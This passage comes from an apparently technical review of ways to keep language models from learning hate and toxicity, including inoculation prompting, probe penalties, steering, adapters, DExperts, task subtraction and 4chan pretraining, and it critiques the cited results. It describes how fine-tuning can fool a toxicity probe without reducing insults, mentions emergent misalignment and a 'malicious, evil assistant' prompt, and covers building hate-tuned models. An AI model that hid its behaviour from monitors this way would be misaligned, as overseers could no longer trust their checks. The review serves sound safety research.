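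These figures show that the ten datasets together made GPT-2 XL resist more often, but not that the stories or their order contributed. A base model has had no training in refusing requests, so almost any set of refusals should improve on 0%. The final three datasets contain refusals and might account for the whole result. In one post, de Guzman asks whether stories based on Carl Jung's idea of accepting one's "shadow" explain the model's resistance. To test this, an experimenter would need to replace those stories with neutral ones of the same length and leave the other datasets unchanged.

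Testing whether the order of the datasets matters would require a copy trained on all ten mixed together. Every copy should also be tested on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would resist every jailbreak. The useful control that requires the least training is a copy of GPT-2 XL trained only on the last three datasets. If it also resisted about two thirds of the attempts, the seven earlier stages would be unnecessary.

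## Limiting what a model learns while it trains on abusive text

Some methods are applied while a model trains on abusive text, unlike further training, which can repair a model only after it has learned to be abusive. These methods are meant to let the model learn what is useful in the text without learning its hostility.

### Useful text that is also abusive

People who argue online often give good reasons and insult each other in the same message. Deleting every hostile reply would therefore remove much of the material that could teach a model to argue well or understand slang. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, give the example of unfiltered social media posts, which contain useful information as well as toxicity that a model shouldn't learn.

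Deleting the bad examples works well if plenty of clean ones remain. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case where only 5% of the examples showed a wanted behaviour without an unwanted one. Models trained on that 5% alone learned the wanted behaviour much less well than models trained on twenty times as many clean examples. Training longer on the few clean examples helped, but in some tests many answers became too poor to score.

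### Inoculation prompting

Two groups independently proposed a simple alternative, inoculation prompting, in October 2025. It adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt and leaves the responses unchanged. When people later use the model without that request, it shows the behaviour less than it would after ordinary training on the same responses.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They rewrote the answers to a set of maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters, and GPT-4.1 learned both habits from them. When every training prompt also said "You always speak in Spanish", the resulting model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. When the training prompts asked for capitals instead, the model answered in ordinary lower-case Spanish.

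The experiment closest to hateful text is by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Qwen-2-7B, a base model, on 24,000 exchanges from a Reddit forum where users state an opinion and invite others to change it. They used the posts as prompts and chose replies that were both persuasive and toxic as the responses. An LLM judge gave the replies an average persuasiveness of 5.82 out of 10, and OpenAI's moderation service gave them an average harassment score of 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1.

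The researchers trained separate copies of the model with five requests for abuse. They compared these with a baseline copy that was trained with a neutral prompt and given a safety instruction when tested. Four of the five requests lowered the harassment score, averaged over five training runs; the exception was a request for a response that would "trigger a moderation API". Requests for a "very mean and disrespectful" reply worked better than the milder request for a "harassing" one. Irrelevant instructions, such as to answer in English, did worse than the four successful requests.

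Wichers and colleagues plot the harassment scores without listing the values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The score also covers abuse of an individual for any reason, so the experiment shows that the method can reduce toxicity, but not whether it reduces hate speech specifically.

The four successful requests also made the model's replies slightly more persuasive. Wichers and colleagues point out that the judge may find polite replies more persuasive, so the model may not have learned to argue better. Counting the relevant reasons in each reply would test more directly whether the model still learned the useful part of the training text.

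In this experiment, inoculation did not make the model more likely to comply with requests for abuse. When the researchers explicitly asked for mean replies, the inoculated model had a lower harassment score than the one trained without inoculation, and the two did not differ significantly on a standard test of harmful requests. However, across all the researchers' experiments, two of the six models became more likely to carry out a request for the unwanted behaviour.

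### Choosing the request

Wichers and colleagues propose a way to choose a request without training a separate model for each candidate, which would take a lot of computing. They give each request to the starting model and measure how much of the unwanted behaviour it produces. The requests that elicit the most should protect best. On the Reddit data, the correlation between elicitation before training and protection after it was 0.69, so the first accounted for a little under half of the variation in the second.

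The correlation of 0.69 is imprecise because it rests on only nine training instructions, four of which have nothing to do with abuse. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.93. Part of the correlation may also come from the difference between requests for abuse and irrelevant instructions, and choosing between two plausible requests is harder. In the paper's other experiments the correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90, except in one where no request elicited the behaviour beforehand, so the test gave no guidance.

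The method can also make a model worse at following instructions in general when the training text is harmless. This happened when requests for abuse were added to training on non-toxic Reddit replies, although the model's toxicity and persuasiveness did not change significantly. A likely reason is that every training example asked for a mean reply and showed a polite one, so the model learned to ignore instructions. This can't be the whole explanation, because a similar mismatch in programming data had no such effect. The problem matters for training on real conversations because most of them are civil.

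In preliminary tests on the Reddit data, Wichers and colleagues also saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training. They suspect that training gradually changes how the model interprets the request, and suggest mixing in ordinary instruction-following examples to prevent this.

### Why asking for abuse can prevent it

Both groups favour the explanation that the request already accounts for the behaviour, so training is less likely to make it the model's default. Training pushes hardest on text to which the model gave a low probability, so an insult with a probability of 0.02 after a neutral prompt gets an upward push of 0.98. If the prompt asks for a mean reply, the insult might already have a probability of 0.40, and the push falls to 0.60. In terms of the two imaginary writers, the request already identifies the writer as abusive, so an abusive reply is only weak evidence about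 writers in general.

Wichers and colleagues turn this idea into a rough formula. If T is how strongly the model shows a trait, then

$$T_{\text{after}}^{\text{neutral}} - T_{\text{before}}^{\text{neutral}} = k\left(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{before}}^{\text{asked}}\right)$$

The left side is the change in the trait when the prompt does not request it. On the right, T_data is the level of the trait in the training responses, and the other term is the level the request elicits from the starting model. The factor k measures how much of what the model learns with the request carries over to prompts without it. The formula assumes that training continues until the model matches the data whenever the request is present.

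This example uses a data level of 0.36, close to that of the Reddit replies, and invented values for the rest. The starting model scores 0.05 on neutral prompts, and k is 0.9. A strong request that elicits a score of 0.30 before training leaves only 0.06 to learn, so the neutral score rises to about 0.10. A weak request that elicits 0.10 leaves 0.26 to learn, so the neutral score rises to about 0.28. Training without any request would raise it to 0.36. This would explain why the strongly worded requests worked best. It may also explain why the request about moderation failed, if it elicited little abuse before training.

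The researchers checked the assumption about k by training GPT-4.1 mini on responses with two chosen traits and measuring eight traits in each of four combinations of data and request. In these 32 comparisons, k was usually close to 1, but somewhat lower for large changes.

The formula also applies to wanted traits, so inoculation can stop a model from learning them. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on replies that were both playful and empathetic, while asking for playfulness. The model didn't become more playful, but it didn't learn empathy either, because playful replies tend to be warm and the request had already drawn out much of the empathy found in the data. When they asked for brevity in replies that were brief and playful, the model still learned to be playful. With abusive text, asking for a mean reply might similarly stop the model from learning to be blunt or to disagree,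 which a developer may want it to learn.

Tan and colleagues suggest that insecure code presented as educational didn't cause emergent misalignment because the educational framing acted as an inoculation prompt. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets.

Another possible explanation is that the model learns to behave badly whenever it sees the added text, whatever the text says. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers. Adding random sentences or neutral instructions left 97% and 95% of the malice that the model learned without inoculation, so the meaning of the request matters. But changing the general instruction at the start of the test conversation removed most of the malice that remained after inoculation, so the behaviour was also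 partly tied to the training context. Prompts that resemble the training request can bring the behaviour back, as *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) found for a related method.

### Penalising toxicity inside the model

Inoculation changes the prompt and leaves the loss alone. Wehner and Fritz changed the loss. They first trained a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values instead of its text. Theirs estimated whether a response was toxic from the values at one layer, averaged over the response's tokens. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small base model, on 10,000 toxic comments with the loss

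$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(h)$$

L_LM is the usual language-modelling loss on the comments. The vector h is the average of the internal values at the chosen layer across the training batch, and p_probe(h) is the probability of toxicity that the probe calculates from h. The weight λ, set to 1, determines how much that probability counts. The probe stays fixed, so training can lower the penalty only by changing the model.

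The researchers then asked each model to respond to 100 unseen toxic comments and used a separate classifier to count the toxic responses. Perplexity, the exponential of the average language-modelling loss, measures how well the model predicts other toxic comments, and lower is better. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen toxic response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

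| Model | Toxic responses | Perplexity on toxic comments | AUC, original probes | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | – | – | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38% | 33.3 | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| With one probe | 35% | 33.4 | 0.942 | 0.973 |
| With ten probes in turn | 35% | 33.6 | 0.958 | 0.957 |

The penalty prevented 3 points of a 16-point rise. Even that reduction is doubtful, because it is only three responses out of 100 from a single training run. In an earlier comparison with apparently the same settings, ordinary fine-tuning gave 40% and ten probes gave 37%, so repeating a run can change the result by almost as much as the probe did. Raising λ from 1 to 1,000 also didn't steadily improve the result.

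The penalty conflicts with the rest of the loss, which still falls when the model predicts each insult in the comments. The perplexities show that the model learned to predict the insults almost as well as it did without the penalty. It can reduce both parts of the loss by lowering the probe's output without becoming less likely to write insults.

A model can do so by shifting all its internal values in the direction that the probe treats as harmless. The probe adds up the internal values with fixed weights and converts the total to a probability. Suppose the total is 2 for a toxic response and −2 for a harmless one, which gives probabilities of 88% and 12%. If training lowers both totals by 3, the probabilities become 27% and 0.7%. The probe now classifies both responses as harmless, although the toxic one still scores higher and neither text has changed. Wehner and Fritz think something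 like this happened, since the AUC of the original probes fell only slightly. Setting a lower threshold would restore much of the probes' accuracy.

The model could also represent toxicity along a direction that the probe doesn't measure. There seem to be many such directions, because ten probes trained on different samples had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. This is a reason to train new probes after fine-tuning, and these could still detect toxic responses well.

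Another possible problem is that the probe was trained on responses the model wrote, while the penalty was applied to comments it read. Training a model to represent insults as harmless when it reads them does not necessarily make it less likely to write them.

Wehner and Fritz had more success when they used the probe to choose preference pairs. The model wrote five responses to each prompt, the probe picked the least and most toxic, and DPO trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. Toxic responses fell from 23% to 14% with one probe, and to 11% when an ordinary text classifier chose the pairs. This version doesn't train the model to imitate abusive text, which avoids a conflict between two parts of the loss but also means it can't solve the problem of learning useful content from that text.

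### Steering towards the trait during training

Wang and colleagues used steering to change what a finished model wrote. Researchers can also steer a model towards an unwanted trait during training, then stop steering when training ends. They add a multiple of a persona vector, a direction associated with the trait, to the model's activations at one layer.

To find this vector, Grant and colleagues had a language model write some answers that showed the trait and others that showed its opposite. They then subtracted the average internal values for the second group from those for the first. Using the vector resembles inoculation because it supplies the trait, so the model doesn't need to learn it during training.

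They compared the two methods on an "evil" trait, which an LLM judge scored from 0 to 100. A very strong defence can prevent a model from learning anything, so they used a second version of the data, in which every answer was also in capitals, to choose strengths at which the model still learned about half of that harmless habit. The last two rows of the table describe the model just before training on the stronger data.

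| Measure | No defence | Steering | Inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score after mildly malicious data | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Evil score after strongly malicious data | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Capital letters learned | 99.4% | 50.8% | 54.8% |
| Loss on the malicious answers | 3.70 | 3.97 | 3.36 |
| Push along the persona vector | 0.012 | −0.021 | 0.002 |

At these settings the two methods protected about equally well, and with either one the model learned only about half of the harmless habit. Stronger versions prevented nearly all the malice but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. A developer who uses either method on abusive forum text should therefore check how much useful content the model still learns.

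The last two rows show that similar results can have different causes. Inoculation lowered the loss on the malicious answers, as one would expect if the request accounts for them, whereas steering at this strength raised it. The final row is the cosine similarity between the persona vector and the direction in which training pushes the model's internal values. Without a defence, training pushed them towards the trait. Inoculation reduced this push to almost zero, and steering reversed it.

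A reversal makes sense if the vector adds more malice than the model needs to match the text. Training would then correct the excess by lowering the model's own contribution, which stays low when the researchers remove the vector. Consistent with this explanation, the steered model's internal values after training lay further from the evil direction than the starting model's, while the inoculated model's lay slightly closer.

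Grant and colleagues tested whether this push matters by manipulating it during a shorter round of training. Forcing it away from the trait lowered the evil score after malicious data from 90.0 to 0.5, and forcing it towards the trait gave a score of 97.7 even after normal data. But removing the push completely still left a score of 89.6 in a model trained without either defence, so training could evidently produce the trait in other ways. Removing it also weakened the protection from steering without eliminating it and made no difference to inoculation, so the push along this one direction explains part of how steering works and little of how inoculation does.

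The difference matters for a model that is already hateful. When a strongly malicious model was trained on more malicious answers, steering lowered its malice score by 61.0 points compared with undefended training, while inoculation lowered it by only 0.7. Inoculation did poorly partly because its request was chosen at random from three different ones. With a single fixed request, it did reduce malice in a mildly malicious model, but by much less than steering did.

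Neither inoculation nor steering is better in every case. In Llama-3.1-8B, the evil score was 0.9 after inoculation and 55.8 after steering. With steering, a vector for evil protected Qwen against learning flattery, but a vector for flattery gave little protection against learning evil. A general "evil" vector might offer some protection against hate, although Grant and colleagues didn't test this. A vector derived from hateful answers would be the more obvious choice.

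### Adapters for behaviour that a model refuses

Inoculation prompting needs a starting model that will do what the request asks. Instruction-tuned models usually refuse to write hate speech, so the request elicits little of it and leaves most of the behaviour to be learned. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the request with a set of LoRA matrices. They first train one pair of matrices on text that shows only the unwanted trait. They then freeze that pair and train a second on the mixed data. During this second stage the model's weights are

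$$W + B_{\text{bad}}A_{\text{bad}} + B_{\text{task}}A_{\text{task}}$$

Afterwards they discard the first pair's product and keep the second's. Since the first pair already produces the unwanted trait, training pushes the second less strongly toward it.

One of their nine tests involved hate speech. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on hateful answers written in capitals, intending it to learn only the capitals. They then tested it on messages from real chatbot conversations, so the result concerns hate speech that users hadn't asked for. The adapters suppressed the hate speech, but inoculation prompting did not. Steering also appears to have worked, since it did well in two of the three tests of hard-to-elicit behaviour and failed only the one on flattery.

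This is the most direct evidence that a method applied while a model trains on hateful text can prevent hateful output, but it comes from one model and one dataset. Across all nine tests, the adapters gave a better balance between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, but the confidence intervals are too wide to show how much better. The intervals account for variation between answers but not between training runs.

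The simplest adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits, but the model also lost some of the wanted ones. Two other versions, in which the model learned when to apply the adapter and how strongly, kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. The simplest version also produced the fewest unexpected triggers for the unwanted behaviour. An adapter with random values gave no protection, which suggests that the protection depends on the trait the adapter has learned.

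Adapters trained on a different collection of text from the main training data worked about as well as closely matched ones, so a single hateful adapter could serve several experiments. Anyone who attaches the adapter to the starting model gets a hate-tuned model, so the adapter needs the same containment as a complete hateful model.

### Using the request on only part of the data

Adding a request for abuse to every prompt gives a model no example of how to behave when nobody asks for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues address this with stratified inoculation prompting. They set aside the few examples they are confident are clean and pair them with varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted behaviour. They add the usual request to all other examples. The clean examples make up 5% of the data, but the researchers repeat them until they account for 25% of the training.

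They tested the method on six combinations of traits, including flattery and dangerous medical advice but not toxicity or hate speech. On average, it reduced the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts more than standard inoculation did, and kept more of the wanted one. Repetition alone doesn't explain the improvement, because when they repeated the same clean examples equally often but kept the request on all of them, the results were better than standard inoculation but worse than the stratified version.

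The clean examples also have to show the trait the model should learn. In one test, the wanted trait was answering in French and the unwanted one was writing in capitals. When the clean answers weren't in French, the model used little more French after training than before. For the Reddit data, the clean examples would need to be both civil and persuasive, since bland, polite replies probably wouldn't teach the model to argue.

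A stratified model still shows the unwanted behaviour when someone asks for it. When clean answers replaced up to half of the bad ones paired with that request in the training data, the behaviour decreased roughly in proportion, while the wanted trait remained strong.

Sorting real forum text into clean and abusive parts would require a classifier, which would make some errors. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues put bad examples among the supposedly clean ones, the unwanted trait increased substantially, but putting clean examples among those with the request made little difference. A developer should therefore treat doubtful replies as abusive, even if this leaves few clean ones. However, the errors in the experiment were random, whereas a toxicity classifier is most likely to miss hate expressed politely or by implication. If those replies end up in the clean set, the method would repeat them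 several times and teach the model that they are normal.

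## Using a hateful model to reduce hateful output

Riché and colleagues trained a hateful adapter and then discarded it. Others have applied the same general idea by deliberately building a toxic model, or finding a direction for toxicity inside an ordinary model, and then subtracting it. Most of them wanted to make ordinary models less toxic, so their results are only indirect evidence about controlling a hate-tuned model.

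### Subtracting a toxic model's scores

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used three models to choose each token. The base model writes the text, and two smaller or equally large models adjust its choices. One of these, the clean model, has been through fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, and the other, the toxic model, on toxic ones. Every possible next token gets the score

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + a\,(z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{toxic}})$$

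where z is the base model's own score and a sets the strength of the correction. Softmax then turns the new scores into probabilities as usual. Here is an invented example with three possible words and a = 1.

| Word | Base | Clean | Toxic | New score | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| insult | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 51% | 5% |
| reply | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 31% | 59% |
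| question | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 19% | 36% |

The toxic model scores "insult" 2.5 points higher than the clean model does, so the word loses 2.5 points, and the other two words gain half a point each. Since the correction depends on context, it can also affect words that no blocklist would contain. In one of the paper's illustrations, the harmful continuation begins with an ordinary pronoun.

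The clean model was trained on non-toxic comments from the same source, so features that both kinds of comment share, such as informality, largely cancel out. Without the clean model, the base model's scores replace its scores in the formula, and the correction penalises anything more typical of online comments than of general web text. This version applies, to each token, the comparison proposed in GPT-4chan's documentation for detecting toxicity.

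Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 Large as the base model and tested it on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the collection by Gehman and colleagues. The second column of the table gives the share of prompts for which Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations as toxic. Perplexity here measures how poorly a larger GPT-2 predicts the output, so a high value suggests less fluent text.

| Method | At least one toxic continuation | Perplexity of output |
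|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Clean model alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| Base and toxic models only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| All three, small clean and toxic models | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| All three, large clean and toxic models | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The clean model on its own was hardly less toxic than GPT-2, so most of the benefit came from the contrast with the toxic one. Subtracting the toxic model alone also reduced toxicity a great deal, but made the text less fluent and more repetitive. The small models reduced toxicity as much as the large ones, but with a greater loss of fluency.

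Human raters also found the output less toxic than GPT-2's and equally fluent. The difference in toxicity was only about 10%, probably because both models usually continue harmless prompts harmlessly. With a small version of GPT-3, the same two correcting models reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%. Liu and colleagues had access only to GPT-3's 100 most probable tokens at each step, so the method doesn't require the base model's weights.

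The method also needed little toxic text. With about 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of non-toxic text, its output was still far less toxic than GPT-2's, although more data improved the result. A project that needs a toxic model for this purpose can therefore use a small one trained on a small collection.

### Implicit hate and slower generation

In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (May 2026), Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar replicated the method on GPT-2 Small, using the clean and toxic models that Liu and colleagues had released. They generated one 20-token continuation for each prompt in a subset of the same prompts. Perspective scored 4.2% of GPT-2's continuations as toxic without the correction and none with it.

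That perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the original test sampled 25 continuations per prompt. If 11.8% of prompts produce at least one toxic continuation in 25, the average rate for a single continuation could be as low as about 0.5%, and a modest sample of single continuations could easily contain no toxic ones.

The researchers then used prompts from ToxiGen, whose statements demean minority groups without slurs or swearing. Perspective scored 1.5% of the corrected model's continuations as toxic. Some presented stereotypes as facts, and others phrased insults as compliments. Surana and colleagues suggest that the toxic model's training data contained mostly explicit abuse, so its scores did little to identify polite abuse. This is plausible because the method can suppress only text to which the toxic model assigns a higher probability than the clean model does.

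However, the experiment doesn't show how much weaker the method is against implicit hate. The researchers didn't run uncorrected GPT-2 on the ToxiGen prompts, so the 1.5% toxicity rate could be a large improvement or none at all. They also allowed 30 tokens per continuation instead of 20, which left more room for toxic text. Perspective often misses implicit hate, so the true rate could be well above 1.5%.

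Generation took about 2.0 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for GPT-2 alone. Three models of equal size should need roughly three times as much computation, so part of the tenfold slowdown probably comes from how the researchers ran them. On the ToxiGen prompts, the time rose to 3.2 seconds. Generating 50% more tokens would take about 3.0 seconds, which accounts for most of the increase. Surana and colleagues think the method does more computation on difficult prompts, but it performs the same calculation for every token and doesn't search for safer wording.

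They recommend training the toxic model on implicit hate. That might well improve the correction, but it would also create a model that writes abuse which filters struggle to catch.

### A toxic model trained on generated text

In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) generated their own toxic training data instead of relying on an existing corpus. They gave GPT-2 Large toxic prompts and fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on about 130,000 of its continuations. Then, at each step of generation, they took GPT-2 Large's ten most probable tokens and favoured those that the toxic model scored lowest. The average Perspective score fell from 49 to 26 out of 100 on toxic prompts and from 22 to 14 on story-writing prompts. Generation was only about 40% slower, because the toxic model was much smaller than GPT-2 Large.

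Reversing the ranking raised the score on toxic prompts to 58, so anyone with the two models can use them to increase toxicity as well as reduce it. The correction also roughly halved how often the output mentioned minority groups. The toxic model has probably learned that names of groups are common in abuse, so subtracting its scores makes harmless mentions less likely too. The ranking did not use GPT-2 Large's own probabilities for the ten tokens, which could have made the output less fluent, but Xu and colleagues measured only the variety of words, not fluency.

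### Subtracting the weight change

DExperts needs the toxic model every time it generates a token. Task arithmetic needs it only once. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned a model on toxic comments, recorded how far each weight had moved, and moved the original weights the opposite way:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta_{\text{start}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{start}} - \lambda\tau$$

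Here θ stands for all of a model's weights, τ is called the task vector, and λ sets the size of the step. If toxic tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and λ is 0.5, the edited weight is 0.485. The edited model is the same size as the original and runs just as fast.

The researchers tested GPT-2 Large by generating 1,000 texts from the opening "I don't care if this is controversial" and scoring them with Detoxify. Perplexity in this table measures how well each model predicts Wikipedia text.

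| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Subtraction reduced the number of toxic texts from 48 to 8 in 1,000. The random vector had no effect, so the reduction depended on the direction of the change. Ilharco and colleagues chose the largest λ that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original, so the small rise in perplexity isn't an independent result. They could remove most of the toxicity within that limit.

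Smaller models benefited less. The rate fell from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. Toxicity also fell in tests with Gehman and colleagues' prompts, but plenty remained on the hardest ones.

The researchers also tried training the model directly against the toxic comments, by raising its loss on them. None of the output counted as toxic, so the model would have ranked first on toxicity alone, but its perplexity exceeded ten billion and it no longer produced usable language.

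Like the scores in DExperts, a task vector contains more than toxicity. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain subtraction could not make Llama-2-7B much less toxic without harming its other abilities. The paper instead compares the toxic vector with seven vectors from unrelated fine-tuning, including on physics books and Roman novels, and removes what they share before subtracting. This reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the control tasks. A hate experiment could use the neutral-tuned model in a similar way, by subtracting the difference between the hate-tuned and neutral-tuned weights. That difference should exclude some of the change that any fine-tuning on text of that form would cause.

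### Starting from a model that is already hateful

Both kinds of subtraction can give good but uninformative results if they are applied carelessly to a hate-tuned model. If researchers subtract the whole task vector from the hate-tuned model that produced it, they only undo their own training and recover the starting model. In DExperts, if the hate-tuned model is both the base and the toxic model and a = 1, its scores cancel and the output comes entirely from the clean model.

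A useful test would be for one group to fine-tune a model on one hateful corpus and another group to build the vector or the toxic model from a second. If subtraction still reduced the first model's hateful output, it would have captured something general about hateful text.

Ilharco and colleagues' image experiments give a reason to expect difficulty, since subtraction worked best when the fine-tuning that produced the vector had greatly improved performance on the task. A model that already shows a behaviour strongly has little left to learn from more examples, so the change in its weights gives a less clear direction. Building the vector from the original model would avoid this problem, but a researcher who receives a hateful model from elsewhere may not have the original.

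### Pretraining on 4chan text

The methods above keep the toxic text out of the model that writes the final output. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately include it in pretraining, the model's first round of training on general text. They argue that a model that has seen more toxic text at this stage is easier to make non-toxic afterwards.

The researchers trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, from scratch. The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text came from the same 4chan board that Kilcher used. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The training data for each version totaled between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained each version twice.

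They then applied activation steering. They used a probe for each attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) to look for heads whose internal values separated toxic from harmless statements. During generation, they pushed the values of 30 heads away from the toxic side, at one of three strengths. They also tried prompting the model to write respectful, unbiased text.

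The table compares the model trained only on clean text with the one trained on 10% 4chan posts. The toxicity scores come from Perspective and run from 0 to 100. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text.

| 4chan share and control | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0%, prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| 0%, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
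| 0%, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0%, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10%, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10%, prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10%, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10%, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10%, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The 4chan posts made the model more toxic when it was not controlled, but at every steering strength it was less toxic than the clean model. The steered models' toxicity fell until the 4chan share reached about 10%, then rose, but stayed below that of the steered clean model. Li and colleagues consider 10% the best share for a model and dataset of this size and expect that others will need to find their own.

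Comparing the two models at the same nominal steering strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because strong steering also damaged it more, raising its loss by 0.61, against 0.28 for the clean model. Comparing settings with similar losses is fairer. Medium steering of the 4chan model gives a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the clean model gives 2.88. At these settings, the 4chan model does much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Comparing weak steering of the 4chan model with medium steering of the clean one shows almost the same pattern, with a large gain on ToxiGen and almost none on RealToxicityPrompts.

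One possible reason is that the probes were trained on ToxiGen statements. If the steering used the directions they found, it may have worked better on ToxiGen's prompts than on other text. The gain on ToxiGen still matters for hate speech because its toxic prompts concern minority groups, but the steering should also be tested on prompts from other sources.

The results with preference training are in some ways stronger, because they don't depend on those probes. Li and colleagues applied DPO with a general collection of preferred and rejected answers. The clean model then scored 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts and 38.9 on ToxiGen, while the 10% model scored 13.0 and 27.5. Their losses were nearly equal, at 2.71 and 2.73. With ordinary instruction tuning, the scores differed by only about two points on each set.

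With strong steering, prompts built to force harmful answers succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. With 200 prompts per model, that difference is uncertain by about ten points either way, so it could be due to chance.

### The entanglement explanation

Why would toxic text make toxicity easier to remove? Li and colleagues start from the idea that a model represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features have to share directions. They define the entanglement of feature i as

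$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each v is a direction of length one. The value is the largest overlap between that feature and any other. Suppose the direction for toxicity overlaps by 0.8 with a direction for discussing religion. Pushing the model five units away from toxicity then also moves it four units along the religion direction, and its writing about religion may suffer. With an overlap of 0.2, the same push moves it only one unit.

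A feature that is rare in the training data may get a poorly separated direction. The researchers tested this on a tiny model with four internal dimensions and twelve features, each a short repeating sequence. The average entanglement in that space can't be lower than about 0.43, and ordinary features averaged about 0.8. A feature with few training examples was more entangled than the rest, and its entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added examples.

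The evidence from OLMo-1B is less direct. Toxicity probes were more accurate on average in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one, and more heads had unusually accurate probes. Accurate probes show that the model represents toxicity clearly, but they don't show that the toxicity direction overlaps little with other directions. Li and colleagues didn't report the entanglement measure for the language models.

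The loss figures also don't fit the explanation well. If toxicity were less entangled with other features in the 4chan model, the same amount of steering should raise its loss less, but strong steering raised it more than in the other model. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the same steering setting may have changed the 4chan model's activations more. Measuring how much toxicity overlaps with other features in both models would be a better test.

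### How far the 4chan result goes

The experiment used one small model design and relatively little training text. Perspective provided all the toxicity scores, so politely worded contempt might have scored low. The researchers also didn't train a version with the same amount of civil forum text in place of the 4chan posts. Those posts add slang, argument and conversation to filtered web pages, so some of the benefit could come from these features.

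The biggest obstacle to applying Li and colleagues' results to hate-tuned models is that they trained OLMo-1B on 4chan posts during pretraining, not fine-tuning. The posts were mixed with nine times as much clean text, and the model was still forming its internal representations. A hate-tuned model has already formed its representations before it is trained on concentrated abuse. Fine-tuning might sharpen its direction for toxicity, or it might mostly make toxic output the default. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, and it gives no reason to expect a model fine-tuned on 4chan to be safer.

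Later work on pretraining supports part of the argument. For *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. The base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue harmful prompts. The best models started with safe text and were given text about harmful subjects after 20% or 60% of training. But that text consisted of rewritten versions that explained why the material was harmful, together with examples of refusals. These results therefore show a benefit from learning about harmful content, which doesn't require training on raw abuse.

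*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering out documents about biological threats left models without dangerous knowledge and made that knowledge hard to restore by later training. The paper distinguishes technical knowledge, which a model can't easily invent if it never saw it, from behavior such as rudeness, which takes very little knowledge. This may explain why filtering doesn't seem to protect as well against toxicity.

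*IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses training-data attribution to find the toxic text that most affects a model and suppresses that text's influence during training. It reports much lower toxicity with little loss of usefulness, in models of up to billions of parameters. So adding toxic text and weakening its influence have both reduced toxicity, but in different experiments. Until someone compares the two approaches on the same model, the 10% figure is a poor basis for a training policy.

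Relying on later control is also risky in practice, because anyone who runs the weights without that control gets the more toxic model. Without steering, the 4chan model scored 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts and the clean model scored 31.2.

### Whether the toxic model is needed

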